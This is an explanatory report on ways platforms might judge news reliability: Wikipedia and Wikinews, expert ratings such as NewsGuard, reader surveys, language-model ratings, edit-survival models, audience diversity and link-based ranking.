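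Coverage on this scale is still common. Benton's *At 25, Wikipedia shows news doesn't need to look like news* (2026) describes the article on the killing of Renee Good in Minneapolis in January 2026. Later that month, the article had 2,204 edits by 331 people, 169 footnotes, and more than 1,000 signed comments on its talk page. But counts of edits and footnotes don't show how many false statements readers saw before someone removed them.

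Some people edit news articles to mislead or offend. In the first day after the American activist Charlie Kirk died in 2025, volunteers removed abusive edits from his biography within minutes or seconds, according to a report by Stephen Harrison quoted in White's *Activity tagged "Wikipedia: breaking news"*. Skilled partisans are harder to deal with. Kurek and colleagues interviewed 13 experienced editors of English Wikipedia's articles on the war in Ukraine. Accounts on both sides caused trouble in these articles, and the most damaging were long-standing editors who knew how to twist the site's policies in their side's favour. Wikipedia restricted the whole subject to accounts that met the 500-edit threshold, which reduced the disruption but did not end it.

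Several of the 13 editors felt burnt out or frustrated. They considered Wikipedia better than social media at stopping false information, but they were judging their own work. The researchers had also looked for people who had kept editing month after month, and those who had quit might have been less positive.

In all these cases, professional reporters supplied most of the facts, and the event was prominent enough to attract many editors. Few posts in a feed draw on professional reporting or cover events that prominent.

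### Wikinews

Wikinews is the closest comparison because, like Wikipedia, it was hosted by the Wikimedia Foundation and let anyone write and edit. It opened in November 2004. Contributors summarised other outlets' reports and did some original reporting, including an interview with Shimon Peres, then president of Israel. From 2008, a volunteer reviewer had to approve each story before publication (koavf, Asked42 and colleagues, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation closes Wikinews after 21 years*). Wikinews also locked each story 14 days after publication to preserve it as a record.

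*It's time to stop pretending the English-language Wikinews is a viable project* (Cuerden, 2013) found that six users made 72% of the edits and that no news appeared on 24 of the 61 days in May and June 2013. Wikipedia's editors removed the link to Wikinews from their front page that year. The Wikimedia Foundation ended editing on all 31 language editions of Wikinews on 4 May 2026, when they had about 700 active editors in total. The English edition had published 2,579 original reports in 21 years, or about ten a month.

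Wikipedia covered many of the same events as Wikinews, with far more contributors. In 2024 a man set himself on fire outside the court where Donald Trump was on trial, and both sites had an article that day. The Wikinews story had five contributors and the Wikipedia article had 70, according to The Desk's *Wikimedia Foundation considers closing Wikinews* (2025).

Erik Möller, a former deputy director of the Wikimedia Foundation who took part in the discussions that led to Wikinews, told Mitchsavl (2026, *Wikinews*) that a short, incomplete news story soon stops being useful, unlike a short, incomplete encyclopedia article. Volunteers therefore had to write and check finished stories every day, and few could keep that up.

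In *Why Wikipedia beats Wikinews as a collaborative journalism project* (Seward, 2010), the journalism teacher Andrew Lih said that Wikipedia's formulaic style makes it easy for strangers to write together, and that they can add each new fact to the existing article. On Wikinews, an update meant a new article that repeated the background. Lih also thought that wikis were poorly suited to deadlines and storytelling. Because Wikinews reviewed stories before publishing them, a shortage of reviewers could delay a story until it was no longer news.

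The consultation on closing Wikinews concluded that "News articles are not a good fit for the wiki model", as Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues report in *Offline* (2026). Some contributors complained on a noticeboard of the Wikimedia Foundation (2026) that the task force had written its report before consulting them and that the foundation's decision was practically settled in advance. The foundation said that most visits to Wikinews came from bots, but koavf and colleagues cite statistics showing more human than crawler traffic on the English and Chinese editions over the previous year.

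Lack of money can't fully explain why Wikinews did so much worse than Wikipedia, whose editors are also unpaid. But Wikipedia already had an enormous readership and drew on the same volunteers, so Wikinews might have done better without such a large competitor. The foundation also didn't find out what paid staff could have achieved. Its chief executive in 2018, Katherine Maher, had doubts about putting more resources into Wikinews, according to Giardina's *Wikimedia Foundation is shutting down news project Wikinews*. Möller supported the closure but still thinks a similar project could succeed with crowdfunding or other financial support, and perhaps a narrower focus.

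### WikiTribune, WT.Social and Trust Café

In 2017 Wales opened WikiTribune, a crowdfunded news site meant to combine reporting by paid journalists with fact-checking by volunteers. He had called for a "hybrid model" of journalism years earlier but had no design in mind, according to The Wikipedian's *Does WikiTribune Even Stand a Chance?*.

RealKM's *The Problem With WikiTribune* argued that a team of ten was very small for a site that promised global news. It also objected to relying on volunteers for core journalistic work. Reporters often have to piece a story together from several sources and find people willing to answer questions, and a professional has more time for this than a hobbyist. WikiTribune laid off its journalists in 2018. The site was too small to show whether combining professional journalists with volunteers was the wrong idea or just needed more money.

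In 2019 Wales launched WT.Social, a social network without advertising that grew out of WikiTribune. More than 160,000 people signed up within about a day, according to Downes, who was on the waiting list and paid $12 to join. Members could create "subwikis", or groups on particular subjects. Wales also promised to let them edit misleading headlines, which would have given posts some of the shared ownership of a Wikipedia article.

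Its successor, Trust Café, was to replace likes with members' trust votes. People can like a post because it is funny or insults someone they dislike, whereas trusting its author is closer to the judgement Wikipedia's editors make about a source. Still, people may trust whoever shares their politics, and groups of friends can vote for one another.

Neither network became a serious rival to the large platforms, most likely because they had too few active users. Most people had friends and followers elsewhere, and the early rush of sign-ups did not change that. Their small size also makes the networks a poor test of trust votes. Few people have much to gain by cheating on a small network, so the votes could work well there and still fail on a platform where a high score brought an audience of millions.

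### Two attempts at search

Search looks more promising than a feed in that everyone who types the same query could see the same results, so volunteers could improve a shared page much as they do on Wikipedia. Wikia, Wales's for-profit wiki-hosting company, launched an open-source search engine called Wikia Search in 2008 and let users rate its results. It was supposed to compete with the established search engines but closed in 2009 after failing to attract an audience, according to The Signpost's *So, what's a knowledge engine anyway?*.

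A search engine that depends on its users' judgements needs many users before its results improve, but people have little reason to use it until the results are good. Wikipedia faced a similar problem, but a single good article could be useful even when the rest of the site was thin. Someone who uses a search engine every day needs decent answers to thousands of different queries. The failure of Wikia Search is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to start a search engine than of how well volunteers rank results.

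In 2015 the Wikimedia Foundation planned a "Knowledge Engine". A confidential draft obtained by The Signpost described a search engine that would combine human and machine curation, use open data, and let people see how it chose its results. The plan had four stages of 16 to 18 months each. The draft asked the Knight Foundation, an American charity that supports journalism, for $2 million a year for three years. The formal application asked for only $250,000 to fund the first stage, and the Knight Foundation agreed to a one-year grant of that amount starting in September 2015.

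The Wikimedia Foundation did not announce the grant to its volunteers until January 2016. By then the board had removed one of its members, James Heilman, who said that disagreements over how open to be about the project were a key factor in his removal. Wales, who was also on the board, angrily rejected this account. Lila Tretikov, the foundation's executive director, acknowledged that the community should have heard about the project sooner. Tretikov resigned in early 2016, and the foundation's management ended the Knowledge Engine that year, before anyone could test whether volunteers would rank search results well.

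The plans show a problem that any later attempt would face, which is that companies would have a direct financial reason to take part. A draft page on the project discussed "public curation of relevance", which would give people outside the foundation a say in which results appeared first. Andreas Kolbe pointed out in his analysis for The Signpost that this seemed ideal for search engine optimisation, the business of raising a site's position in search results. Kolbe also doubted that the project could ever compete with Google, because the foundation makes its data freely available. If volunteers' choices improved the results, Google could use the same information at once.

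### Building a feed out of Wikipedia

Another approach is to build a feed from Wikipedia without changing the encyclopedia itself. Two experimental systems from 2013 used its editors' activity to find news. *MJ no more* (2013) describes Wikipedia Live Monitor, which flagged a possible breaking story when at least two people made five or more edits to a group of related articles, with gaps of no more than 60 seconds between edits. It then checked social networks for signs that the story was plausible.

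*WikiPulse* (2013), which describes a news portal based on Wikipedia, cites research in which entertainment and sports news appeared on Wikipedia about two hours earlier than on the websites of CNN and Reuters. It also cites evidence that edits alone don't establish that a subject is newsworthy. A burst of edits means that people are paying attention to an article, but the cause may be a dispute between editors rather than a news event such as an earthquake.

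Xikipedia, which the developer Lyra Rebane released in February 2026, looks like a social media feed, but its posts are extracts from Simple English Wikipedia, an edition in basic English. It draws on about 278,000 articles, and when a user likes a post, it shows more from related categories and linked articles, according to AllMind's *A developer turned Wikipedia into a social media-style feed*. The program runs on the user's device and uses no data from other people. At launch it also kept no data after the user closed the tab, according to Boing Boing's *Wikipedia made doomscrollable* (2026). Rebane made it to show how quickly even a basic algorithm can learn what someone engages with, as rebane2001 writes in *Xikipedia*.

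Xikipedia orders its posts by engagement, but junk sites can't get into the feed because everything in it comes from Wikipedia. A user's likes change the mix of subjects but not the text of the articles. The design also avoids most of the difficulties the other projects met, since it has no deadlines, original reporting or authors trying to build a following.

A platform could copy Wikipedia's method by considering only items from reliable sources and then ranking them by engagement. That might suit a news app, but on a general social network it would remove most of what people post, since few posts link to a rated source.

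## Rating sources with experts, readers and language models

Wikipedia's perennial sources list covers only a small share of the sites that users of a large platform link to. To rate the rest, a platform can hire experts, survey its users or use a language model. Researchers have tested user surveys and language models mainly by comparing their ratings with experts' ratings, so the experts' methods matter even to a platform that doesn't buy their ratings.

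### Scoring an outlet by NewsGuard's method

NewsGuard's journalists rate websites on nine criteria worth 100 points in total. A site gets either all the points for a criterion or none, according to NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, last updated in April 2026.

The *Port Ellery Courier*, a hypothetical local news site, is three years old. Its reporting is accurate and well sourced, but its editors fix mistakes without noting the change, the site doesn't say who owns it, and most stories carry the byline "Staff".

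| Criterion | Points available | *Courier*'s score |
|---|---|---|
| Does not publish seriously false or misleading content at a significant level | 22 | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 | 18 |
| Corrects errors openly | 12.5 | 0 |
| Separates news from opinion | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 | 0 |
| Labels advertising | 7.5 | 7.5 |
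| Says who is in charge of content | 5 | 5 |
| Names its writers and gives contact or biographical details | 5 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **75** |

A score of 75 is just high enough to put the *Courier* in the "Generally Credible" band. If it also ran unlabelled sponsored articles, its score would fall to 67.5, or "Credible with Exceptions". NewsGuard calls sites that score below 60 unreliable. It used to mark these sites red and all others green, but now displays the exact score, according to its *Note to Users*.

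Before publishing the score, the analyst would ask the *Courier* for comment, and a senior editor and NewsGuard's chief executives would review the assessment. The *Courier* could then gain 12.5 points by naming its owner and its reporters, without changing its reporting. NewsGuard says more than 2,000 sites have improved their practices after contact with its analysts.

The score combines accuracy with openness, and a site can do well on one but badly on the other. A site with accurate stories and fair headlines that failed everything else would score 50, which counts as unreliable. A site that failed the two heaviest criteria, on false content and responsible reporting, but passed the other seven would score 60 and avoid that label. The second case is unlikely, because a site that keeps publishing falsehoods usually also leaves them uncorrected, which would lower its score to 47.5. Good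 outlets also lose five points if they hide reporters' names to protect them from reprisals, a weakness NewsGuard acknowledges.

### Rating articles and certifying procedures

Ad Fontes Media, another American rating company, starts from individual articles. At least three analysts rate each one for reliability and political bias, according to *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023). The panel is balanced between people who describe their politics as left, right and centre, which makes it harder for one side's views to decide a score. However, each article takes the time of at least three people.

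The Journalism Trust Initiative, started by the press-freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders, certifies an outlet's procedures rather than its output. An outlet describes how it handles matters such as ownership, editorial independence and corrections, and an independent auditor checks the description. Nobody has to rule on whether a story is true, which gives critics less reason to complain of political bias. But an outlet can follow its procedures and still get important stories wrong. Outlets also have to apply, so one can infer little from the lack of a certificate at a site like the *Courier*, which may never have heard of the scheme.

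### How closely expert lists agree

Lin and colleagues compared six sets of expert ratings, including those of NewsGuard, Ad Fontes and Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates outlets for factual accuracy and bias. The correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. The experts mostly agreed on which sites were better, even though they used different criteria.

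They agreed much less on absolute scores. With every list converted to a scale from 0 to 1, 80% of the sites rated by one group of professional fact-checkers scored below 0.60, compared with 29% of those rated by Ad Fontes. This is partly because two-thirds of the sites the fact-checkers rated were hyperpartisan or fake news. Still, a platform that demoted everything below 0.60 would get very different results depending on which list it used. The experts also disagreed about some sites. Common Dreams, a left-wing American site, scored 0.75 with Media Bias/Fact Check, 0.60 with Ad Fontes and 0.03 with the fact-checkers.

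The six lists are not fully independent, so their agreement probably looks stronger than it is. The Iffy Index consists of sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rated low in credibility, and another of the six was compiled from existing lists.

Lin and colleagues also merged the ratings into a single score for 11,520 domains, using a statistical model to fill in missing ratings. Reuters scored 1.00, *The New York Times* 0.86, Fox News 0.53 and Natural News 0.00. Averaging reduces the effect of one rater's quirks but not of a bias that all the raters share. The published scores leave out NewsGuard's ratings because of its terms. The other five lists rated at most 9,714 domains between them, so for at least 1,800 sites the published score is based on estimates of how those five would have rated them.

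### Asking readers

In January 2018 Facebook announced a plan to let readers rate the quality of news sources, which drew criticism, according to MIT News. The concern was that readers might trust whatever suited their politics, or know too little to judge. Pennycook and Rand (2019), in *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*, tested these concerns with two surveys of 1,010 and 970 people. Participants said whether they recognised each of 60 news sites and how much they trusted it. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the same sites.

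The readers' average ratings, with Democrats and Republicans weighted equally, had a correlation of 0.90 with the fact-checkers' ratings. According to Nieman Lab, this was largely because both groups gave very low ratings to hyperpartisan and fake-news sites. They disagreed much more about mainstream outlets. Reader ratings seem well suited to finding junk sites but less useful for choosing between two established newspapers. Since links to junk sites are rare in most feeds, a platform would more often have to choose between established newspapers.

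Participants' unfamiliarity with a site helped indicate that it was unreliable. Only about 15% of participants knew the hyperpartisan sites and 9% the fake-news sites, and those who knew them trusted them far more than those who didn't, according to Columbia Journalism Review. When Pennycook and Rand counted only ratings from people who recognised each site, the crowd became much worse at telling good sources from bad.

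### Weighting both parties equally

Pennycook and Rand's balanced rating is simple to calculate:

balanced rating = (average among Democrats + average among Republicans) ÷ 2

Suppose Democrats give an outlet an average of 4 out of 5 and Republicans give it 2. The balanced rating is 3, regardless of how many raters belong to each party. A simple average would be 3.6 if 80% of raters were Democrats and 2.4 if 80% were Republicans.

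Equal weighting slightly reduces the match with fact-checkers. In a follow-up study, *Will the crowd game the algorithm?* (Epstein, Pennycook and Rand, 2020), Democrats' ratings correlated at 0.88 with the fact-checkers', Republicans' at 0.73 and the balanced ratings at 0.87. Republicans trusted mainstream outlets less than Democrats did, but they did not trust junk sites more. Someone who thinks fact-checkers lean left could take this as evidence against the fact-checkers instead of against Republican readers. A platform that weights the parties equally doesn't have to settle that argument, and it loses very little agreement with the fact-checkers.

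### Do people cheat when ratings affect the feed?

Once ratings affect what people see, some users have a reason to lie. Epstein and colleagues asked 984 Americans to each rate 30 sites from a pool of 89. They told half the participants that the overall results would go to Facebook to help content from trusted sites reach more people.

The warning made little difference to accuracy. Balanced ratings correlated with the fact-checkers' ratings at 0.868 among people who had not been warned and 0.877 among those who had. The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' ratings widened slightly, so some people may have answered strategically, but the two sides' exaggerations roughly cancelled out.

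This is encouraging evidence about ordinary users, but not about organised campaigns. Epstein and colleagues recommend that platforms invite a sample of users to rate sites, as pollsters do, instead of counting votes from anyone who volunteers. Someone with a thousand fake accounts would need many of them to be invited in order to sway the ratings. The experiment was also a single survey run by researchers. People might try harder to cheat if Facebook asked them, or if they had seen an earlier round of ratings reduce a favourite site's audience.

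Small outlets are a bigger problem. Participants recognised only about 30% of the sites, and they overwhelmingly distrusted the ones they didn't know. Mainstream sites scored 0.74 points higher than the others on a five-point scale, but only 0.34 points higher after the researchers adjusted for familiarity. The *Courier* would probably get a low rating from everyone outside Port Ellery, however good its reporting.

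Epstein and colleagues suggest showing people sample articles first, or asking them to rate articles without naming the source and then averaging the ratings for each site. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, tested this kind of article rating on 207 news articles that Facebook had flagged for checking. The average rating from 10 to 15 ordinary readers agreed with the fact-checkers' judgements as well as the fact-checkers agreed with one another, and cost about $0.90 per story, according to Lab Manager. At that price, judging the *Courier* on 20 of its articles would cost about $18.

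### Asking language models

In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2023, updated 2025) gave nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Meta the web addresses of 7,523 news sites. Each model had to rate each site's credibility from 0 to 1 or mark it as unknown. The models could not access the sites, so the test measured what they had learned in training.

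The models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.79 with one another but 0.50 with Lin and colleagues' merged expert scores. Agreement between models is therefore poor evidence that their ratings are accurate, since they were probably trained on much of the same text. Larger models more often gave no rating for obscure sites, while smaller ones made more mistakes. Five of the nine models misidentified the website of the American Lyme Disease Foundation as that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, which has a similar web address.

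Compared with the experts' scores, seven of the nine models also favoured left-leaning American sources over right-leaning ones. When told to answer as a Republican, every model favoured right-leaning sources. Yang and Menczer averaged each model's answers as a Democrat and as a Republican, much as Pennycook and Rand had balanced the ratings of real voters. The average was usually more accurate than either role's answers alone, but about as accurate as the model's answers as an Independent.

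Models still show the political tilt when they can see some of a site's content. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, gave three models the homepage text of 2,302 news sites. The models caught between 85% and 97% of the sites that NewsGuard rated as unreliable. They were worse at recognising reliable ones, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrongly marked 33% of these as unreliable. All three made this mistake substantially more often with right-leaning outlets. Two of the models often gave "local news" as a reason for trusting a site, so they might be easy to fool with a fake local newspaper.

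Language models did much better in a newer test. In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) asked three models to rate 27 American and 20 German outlets, and found correlations of 0.80 to 0.93 between the models' ratings and Media Bias/Fact Check's. But all the outlets were well known enough to appear in public opinion surveys, and the models may have memorised the experts' ratings. One model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, mentioned Media Bias/Fact Check or AllSides, a similar ratings site, in 1.8% of its explanations.

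Wenzel Neves and colleagues also offer a different explanation for the models' politics. For American outlets, the experts' ratings correlated at 0.72 with Democrats' trust and −0.47 with Republicans', though the second figure was not statistically significant. Models that copied the experts would therefore look closer to Democrats even without a lean of their own. That can't be the whole explanation, because studies by Yang and Menczer and by Loru and colleagues measured the models' lean relative to the experts and still found one.

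### Hiding the outlet's name

Models can also judge an outlet by its articles without knowing who published them. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, did this for 300 sites and 25,141 articles. Meta's Llama 3.3 compared each article with evidence from a Google search and classed it as factual, mixed or misleading. It also checked for propaganda, political bias and headlines that didn't match the text. The system then combined the results into ratings for the whole site, giving recent articles more weight:

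weight of an article = 1 ÷ (year of the site's newest article − year of this article + 1)

An article from the latest year counts as 1, one from the year before as 1/2, and one from the year before that as 1/3. If a site published ten factual articles in 2024 and ten misleading ones in 2026, its share of factual articles would be 50% by a simple count but 25% by weight. A site that had recently declined, as CNET did in the view of Wikipedia's editors, would lose its good rating sooner.

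The weighting raised the system's accuracy from 90% to 95% at predicting which of five factual-accuracy ratings Media Bias/Fact Check had given a site. An earlier method that relied more on what the model already knew reached 85%, and most of its errors were on 30 new sites. The newer approach looks the most promising for outlets like the *Courier*. However, *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) warns that matching Media Bias/Fact Check shows agreement with one contested, English-centred standard, not the truth about an outlet.

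All these tests used models released in 2025 or earlier, and the best current ones may do better. But by 2024, general progress in language models had not improved their ratings much. When Yang and Menczer gave the same task to the older GPT-3.5, its ratings also had a correlation of 0.50 with the experts' ratings.

### Cost, coverage, speed and openness

| | Experts | Readers | Language models |
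|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost** | High, since journalists research each site | About $1 per person for 30 sites | Low for a name alone, higher for reading many articles |
| **Small and non-English outlets** | Depends on what the rater chooses to cover | Poor, because people distrust unfamiliar names | Poor from a name alone, more promising from articles |
| **Speed of updating** | Periodic reviews | Quick to repeat, but reputations may lag | Quick if the model reads recent articles |
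| **Openness to inspection** | Often clear criteria, but some raters restrict their data | A platform can publish the questions and every average | Outsiders can rerun open models but can't easily see why they give an answer |

Epstein and colleagues' survey cost about $11 for each of its 89 sites. At that rate, a platform could have readers rate 35,000 sites for about $390,000, although most people would not recognise most of the names. Eldifrawi and colleagues' system read an average of 84 articles per site and made four checks on each, so it needed far more computing than asking a language model one question about a web address.

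Expert ratings are expensive to produce, but they can still cover many outlets. NewsGuard rates more than 35,000 sources, which account for over 95% of online engagement with news, according to its *News Reliability Ratings*. The sources it doesn't rate probably include a very large number of small sites.

For other languages, a platform can combine national lists. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* merges lists, each covering between 13 and 11,519 domains, from raters who have committed to being non-partisan. One input comes from *Courrier International*, a French weekly that translates articles from foreign newspapers and describes its sources. An analyst at Science Feedback turned its written descriptions of 365 European outlets into scores. Language models are not an easy substitute. Wenzel Neves and colleagues got usable answers from them less often when they asked in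 German, and they warn that Media Bias/Fact Check's left–right scale, designed for American politics, may not suit German outlets.

An outlet that wants to challenge its rating needs to know how the rater reached it. NewsGuard gives written reasons, names the people who worked on each assessment and publishes complaints, but it allowed Lin and colleagues to print only five example ratings. That makes it hard for outsiders to check whether NewsGuard treats similar outlets alike. Anyone can repeat the test with an open model, but the result may differ. When Wenzel Neves and colleagues asked each question ten times, the share of answers that matched the most common one ranged from 87% for GPT-OSS to 98% for Mixtral.

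## Computing reliability from Wikipedia edits, links and audiences

Besides asking experts, readers or language models for ratings, a platform can estimate reliability from things people have already done for other reasons, such as editing an encyclopedia, linking to a page or reading a news site. Records of this behaviour can cover far more outlets than a survey, but the behaviour has many causes other than reliability, and outlets can fake some of it once they know platforms use it.

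### Predicting a source's rating from Wikipedia edits

Few of Wikipedia's more than 300 language editions have their own perennial sources list, and those lists are short. *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia* (D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that estimates a web domain's reliability from the record of edits alone. The model doesn't use the text of the articles or the sources, so it works the same way in any language.

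The model uses 52 measurements. Some count how many articles have cited the domain, and others count how many editors have added or removed it and how many of those editors had registered accounts. A third group measures how long citations last. One of the most useful is:

survival share = days an article has cited the site ÷ days since an editor first cited the site there

If an editor cited the hypothetical *Port Ellery Courier* in an article 200 days ago and someone removed the citation after 50 days, the survival share would be 0.25. The model averages this figure over every article that has ever cited the site.

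D'Ignazi and colleagues collected the edit histories of about 84,000 English articles on five topics and about 336,000 versions of them in other languages. They took their reliability labels from the English perennial sources list, counting generally unreliable, deprecated and blacklisted sites as unreliable and leaving out the marginal ones. To test the model, they trained it on all the sites but one, had it predict the remaining site's label, and repeated this for every site.

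| Topic (English Wikipedia) | Unreliable sites caught | Reliable sites recognised | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 85% | 91% | 0.88 |
| Media | 84% | 82% | 0.83 |
| Climate change | 83% | 80% | 0.81 |
| Biology | 80% | 81% | 0.80 |
| History | 69% | 83% | 0.75 |

The F1 score combines how many sites of each kind the model finds with how often its labels are right. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing would score about 0.5 here. For climate change, the strongest clue was who removed links to a site, which was more likely to be unreliable if registered editors made most of the removals.

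The model is much more accurate in editions with more edits to learn from. Its F1 score was about 0.80 in the largest editions and 0.65 in medium-sized ones. On climate change, it beat random guessing in all the largest editions but in only 44% of the small ones. A model trained only on English did worse than guessing in over 70% of small editions, so English editors' habits are a poor guide to those of editors in other languages. A model trained on all languages did better, beating guessing in more than 65% of small editions.

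### What the editing model cannot see

The model doesn't account for why editors keep a link. It wrongly labelled ResearchGate, a site where academics post their own papers, as reliable. Wikipedia's list rates the site as unreliable because nobody reviews what people post there, but editors often link to it for free copies of paywalled journal articles. The model may also underrate specialist sources, which appear in fewer articles, and it can't rate the *Courier* if no article has ever cited it.

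The English test is also partly circular, because English Wikipedia's editors consult the same list that the model is meant to predict. When D'Ignazi and colleagues used only edits from before the list began in 2018, the model did notably worse, about as well as in other languages with similar amounts of data. Some of its accuracy in English therefore probably comes from editors enforcing the list. The result from the earlier edits is a better guide to how the model would do on sites that nobody has rated.

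The model also did poorly against an outside standard. When the researchers retrained it on ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, its F1 score fell to 0.61, and only 32% of the sites it classified as unreliable had low credibility ratings there. English Wikipedia's editors consider Media Bias/Fact Check generally unreliable, so the two standards may differ. But a platform that used the model would adopt Wikipedia's standard, including any bias in it.

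An outlet could raise its score by having people add its links to articles that few editors watch. Accounts are free, but the links have to survive for months to help much, and an editor who spots the pattern can ask for the site to be blacklisted. Someone could also lower a rival's score by registering accounts and deleting citations to that rival. That would be quicker, although other editors could restore the links.

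### WikiTrust and the survival of edits

Adler and de Alfaro (2007), in *A Content-Driven Reputation System for the Wikipedia*, had already used survival to score Wikipedia's authors. The system that grew out of this work, WikiTrust, also scored the text itself and showed low-scoring passages on an orange background in the reader's browser. Adler, de Alfaro and colleagues (2010), in *Reputation Systems for Open Collaboration*, describe how it judged an edit by comparing the version before it (a), the version it produced (b) and a later version (c):

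quality of edit = (d(a, c) − d(b, c)) ÷ d(a, b)

Here d is the amount of change between two versions, measured in words. Suppose an editor adds 20 words and the next editor deletes 5 of them. The first edit's quality is (15 − 5) ÷ 20, or 0.5. It would be 1 if the next editor kept all 20 words and −1 if the next editor deleted them all. Replacing a word counts as half a change, so an author still gets some credit when someone else rewords their sentence.

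An author's reputation then changed according to the size and quality of the edit and the logarithm of the later editor's reputation. Using the logarithm gave experienced editors more influence than newcomers but kept them from dominating. Text gained reputation whenever an editor with a high reputation revised the article and left that text unchanged.

In the French edition, later editors soon undid 23.9% of edits by registered authors with low reputations, compared with 5.7% of all registered authors' edits. Counting an author's past edits predicted this almost as well, but an edit count is easy to inflate. In a sample of 1,000 English articles, text in the lower half of the reputation scale had a 33% chance of deletion in the next revision, compared with 1.9% for text in general. These tests show that past survival predicts future survival, but not that surviving text is true. A plausible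 falsehood could gain reputation each time an editor overlooked it.

In the first design, someone could vandalise an article from a disposable account and earn reputation by repairing it from their main one. The later version gave an author credit only if the editor judging the work had a higher reputation or nobody had reverted the edit for several days. New accounts started with almost no reputation, so a group of fake accounts gained little by approving one another's work. To cheat, someone first had to make useful edits for a long time or gain control of an established account.

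Adler and colleagues say such defences work best where no content is hidden from the wider community. That condition holds on Wikipedia but not in a personalised feed. WikiTrust's server was offline by September 2017.

### Audience diversity

Audience diversity measures how much the political views of an outlet's visitors vary. Bhadani, Yamaya and colleagues (2022), in *Political audience diversity and news reliability in algorithmic ranking*, tested it as a sign of reliability, which they measured with NewsGuard's scores. They used browsing records from 6,890 Americans, covering seven periods between October 2016 and March 2019. Each participant had rated their own partisanship from 1 (strong Democrat) to 7 (strong Republican).

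An outlet's popularity was almost uncorrelated with its reliability (0.03). Audience diversity had a correlation of 0.32 with reliability, or 0.38 after adjustment for the audience's average politics, but it accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in reliability. Among sites with mostly Republican visitors, an increase of one standard deviation in diversity went with a NewsGuard score about 13 points higher, compared with about 3 points higher among sites with mostly Democratic visitors.

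The measure that worked best was the variance:

variance = average of (visitor's position − average position)²

Suppose the *Courier* draws a quarter of its visitors from each of positions 1, 2, 6 and 7. The average position is 4, so the squared distances from it are 9, 4, 4 and 9, and their mean, the variance, is 6.5. A hypothetical rival, the *Ellery Patriot*, draws half its visitors from position 6 and half from position 7. Its average position is 6.5, and every visitor is 0.5 from that average, so the variance is 0.25.

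Bhadani and colleagues added this measure to collaborative filtering, a standard method that predicts a user's interest in a site from the behaviour of similar users, in this case the ten most similar. They estimated interest from the share of a user's visits that went to a site, with less weight for sites that everyone visits. They then added a bonus of between 0 and 1:

bonus = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(variance − 4.25))

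The average variance across all sites is 4.25, so a site with average diversity gets a bonus of 0.5. The table uses invented values of predicted interest for one user who prefers the *Patriot*.

| | *Courier* | *Patriot* |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 6.5 | 0.25 |
| Predicted interest | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Diversity bonus | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| **Final score** | **1.00** | **0.48** |

The bonus, which is large compared with most interest scores, puts the *Courier* first. A site that gets one in 10,000 of everyone's visits would reach the *Patriot*'s interest score of 0.46 only if the user made about 5% of their own visits to it.

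### Reliability gained and relevance lost

To test the method, Bhadani and colleagues hid 30% of the sites each person had visited and had the algorithm rank them. The diversity bonus made the top of the list significantly more reliable than ordinary collaborative filtering did, whether the list had one site or 28. The top of the list was also more reliable than a list of the sites people had visited most. The gains were largest for people who had been visiting the least reliable sites. Ordinary collaborative filtering often recommended sites that were less reliable than the ones people had chosen themselves.

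The bonus made the rankings slightly worse at predicting which sites people visited most, but the loss was statistically significant only for short lists. The researchers also shuffled the bonuses among the sites 1,000 times to test the effect of random changes of the same size. Only 0.2% of the shuffled rankings predicted a person's top site better than the real ranking did, and 2.1% predicted the top ten better.

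The test probably understates the loss of relevance, because it included only sites that the person had chosen to visit. A real feed would also offer unfamiliar sites, and some users might ignore them. The browsing data also couldn't show whether people were satisfied with the new rankings. Ciampaglia, one of the researchers, is building an experimental social media platform to test diversity-based ranking with recruited users, in a project that runs until 2028, according to TRAILS's *Breaking the Loop*.

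*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) describes a similar finding from an internal Facebook study of comment ranking in 2020. Content that drew engagement from a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality, although quality in this study meant things like less bullying and more respectful language, not accuracy.

Audience diversity can be misleading in both directions. If nearly everyone in Port Ellery voted for the same party, the *Courier* would have a low variance however good its reporting. A site read only by independents would have a variance of zero. But a celebrity gossip site might have a high variance because it attracts people of every political view.

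A partisan site could fake a diverse audience by adding fake visitors from the other side. If the *Patriot* had 1,000 real visitors, about 189 fake strong Democrats would raise its variance to the average of 4.25. With a million real visitors, it would need about 189,000. The fake visitors would need histories that made them look like real Democrats, because a platform would normally infer people's politics from their behaviour. Reloading the page from one account wouldn't help if the platform counted each visitor once. The attack therefore looks feasible for a small site and much harder for a large one, especially if the platform is good at detecting fake accounts. Bhadani and colleagues point out that an attacker could also demote a rival by sending it a fake one-sided audience. They suggest measuring diversity with a trusted panel of users, which would make both attacks harder.

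### Links as votes

Search engines have long treated a link as a kind of vote. PageRank, the method on which Google's founders built their search engine, gives more weight to a link from a page that itself has a high score. In its usual form, for a web of N pages:

score of a page = 0.15 ÷ N + 0.85 × Σ (score of each linking page ÷ number of links on that page)

The calculation starts by giving every page the same score, then updates the scores repeatedly until they settle. A page with a score of 0.02 and ten links adds 0.0017 to the score of each page it links to. The formula does not measure accuracy, and people link to pages they find entertaining or want to criticise.

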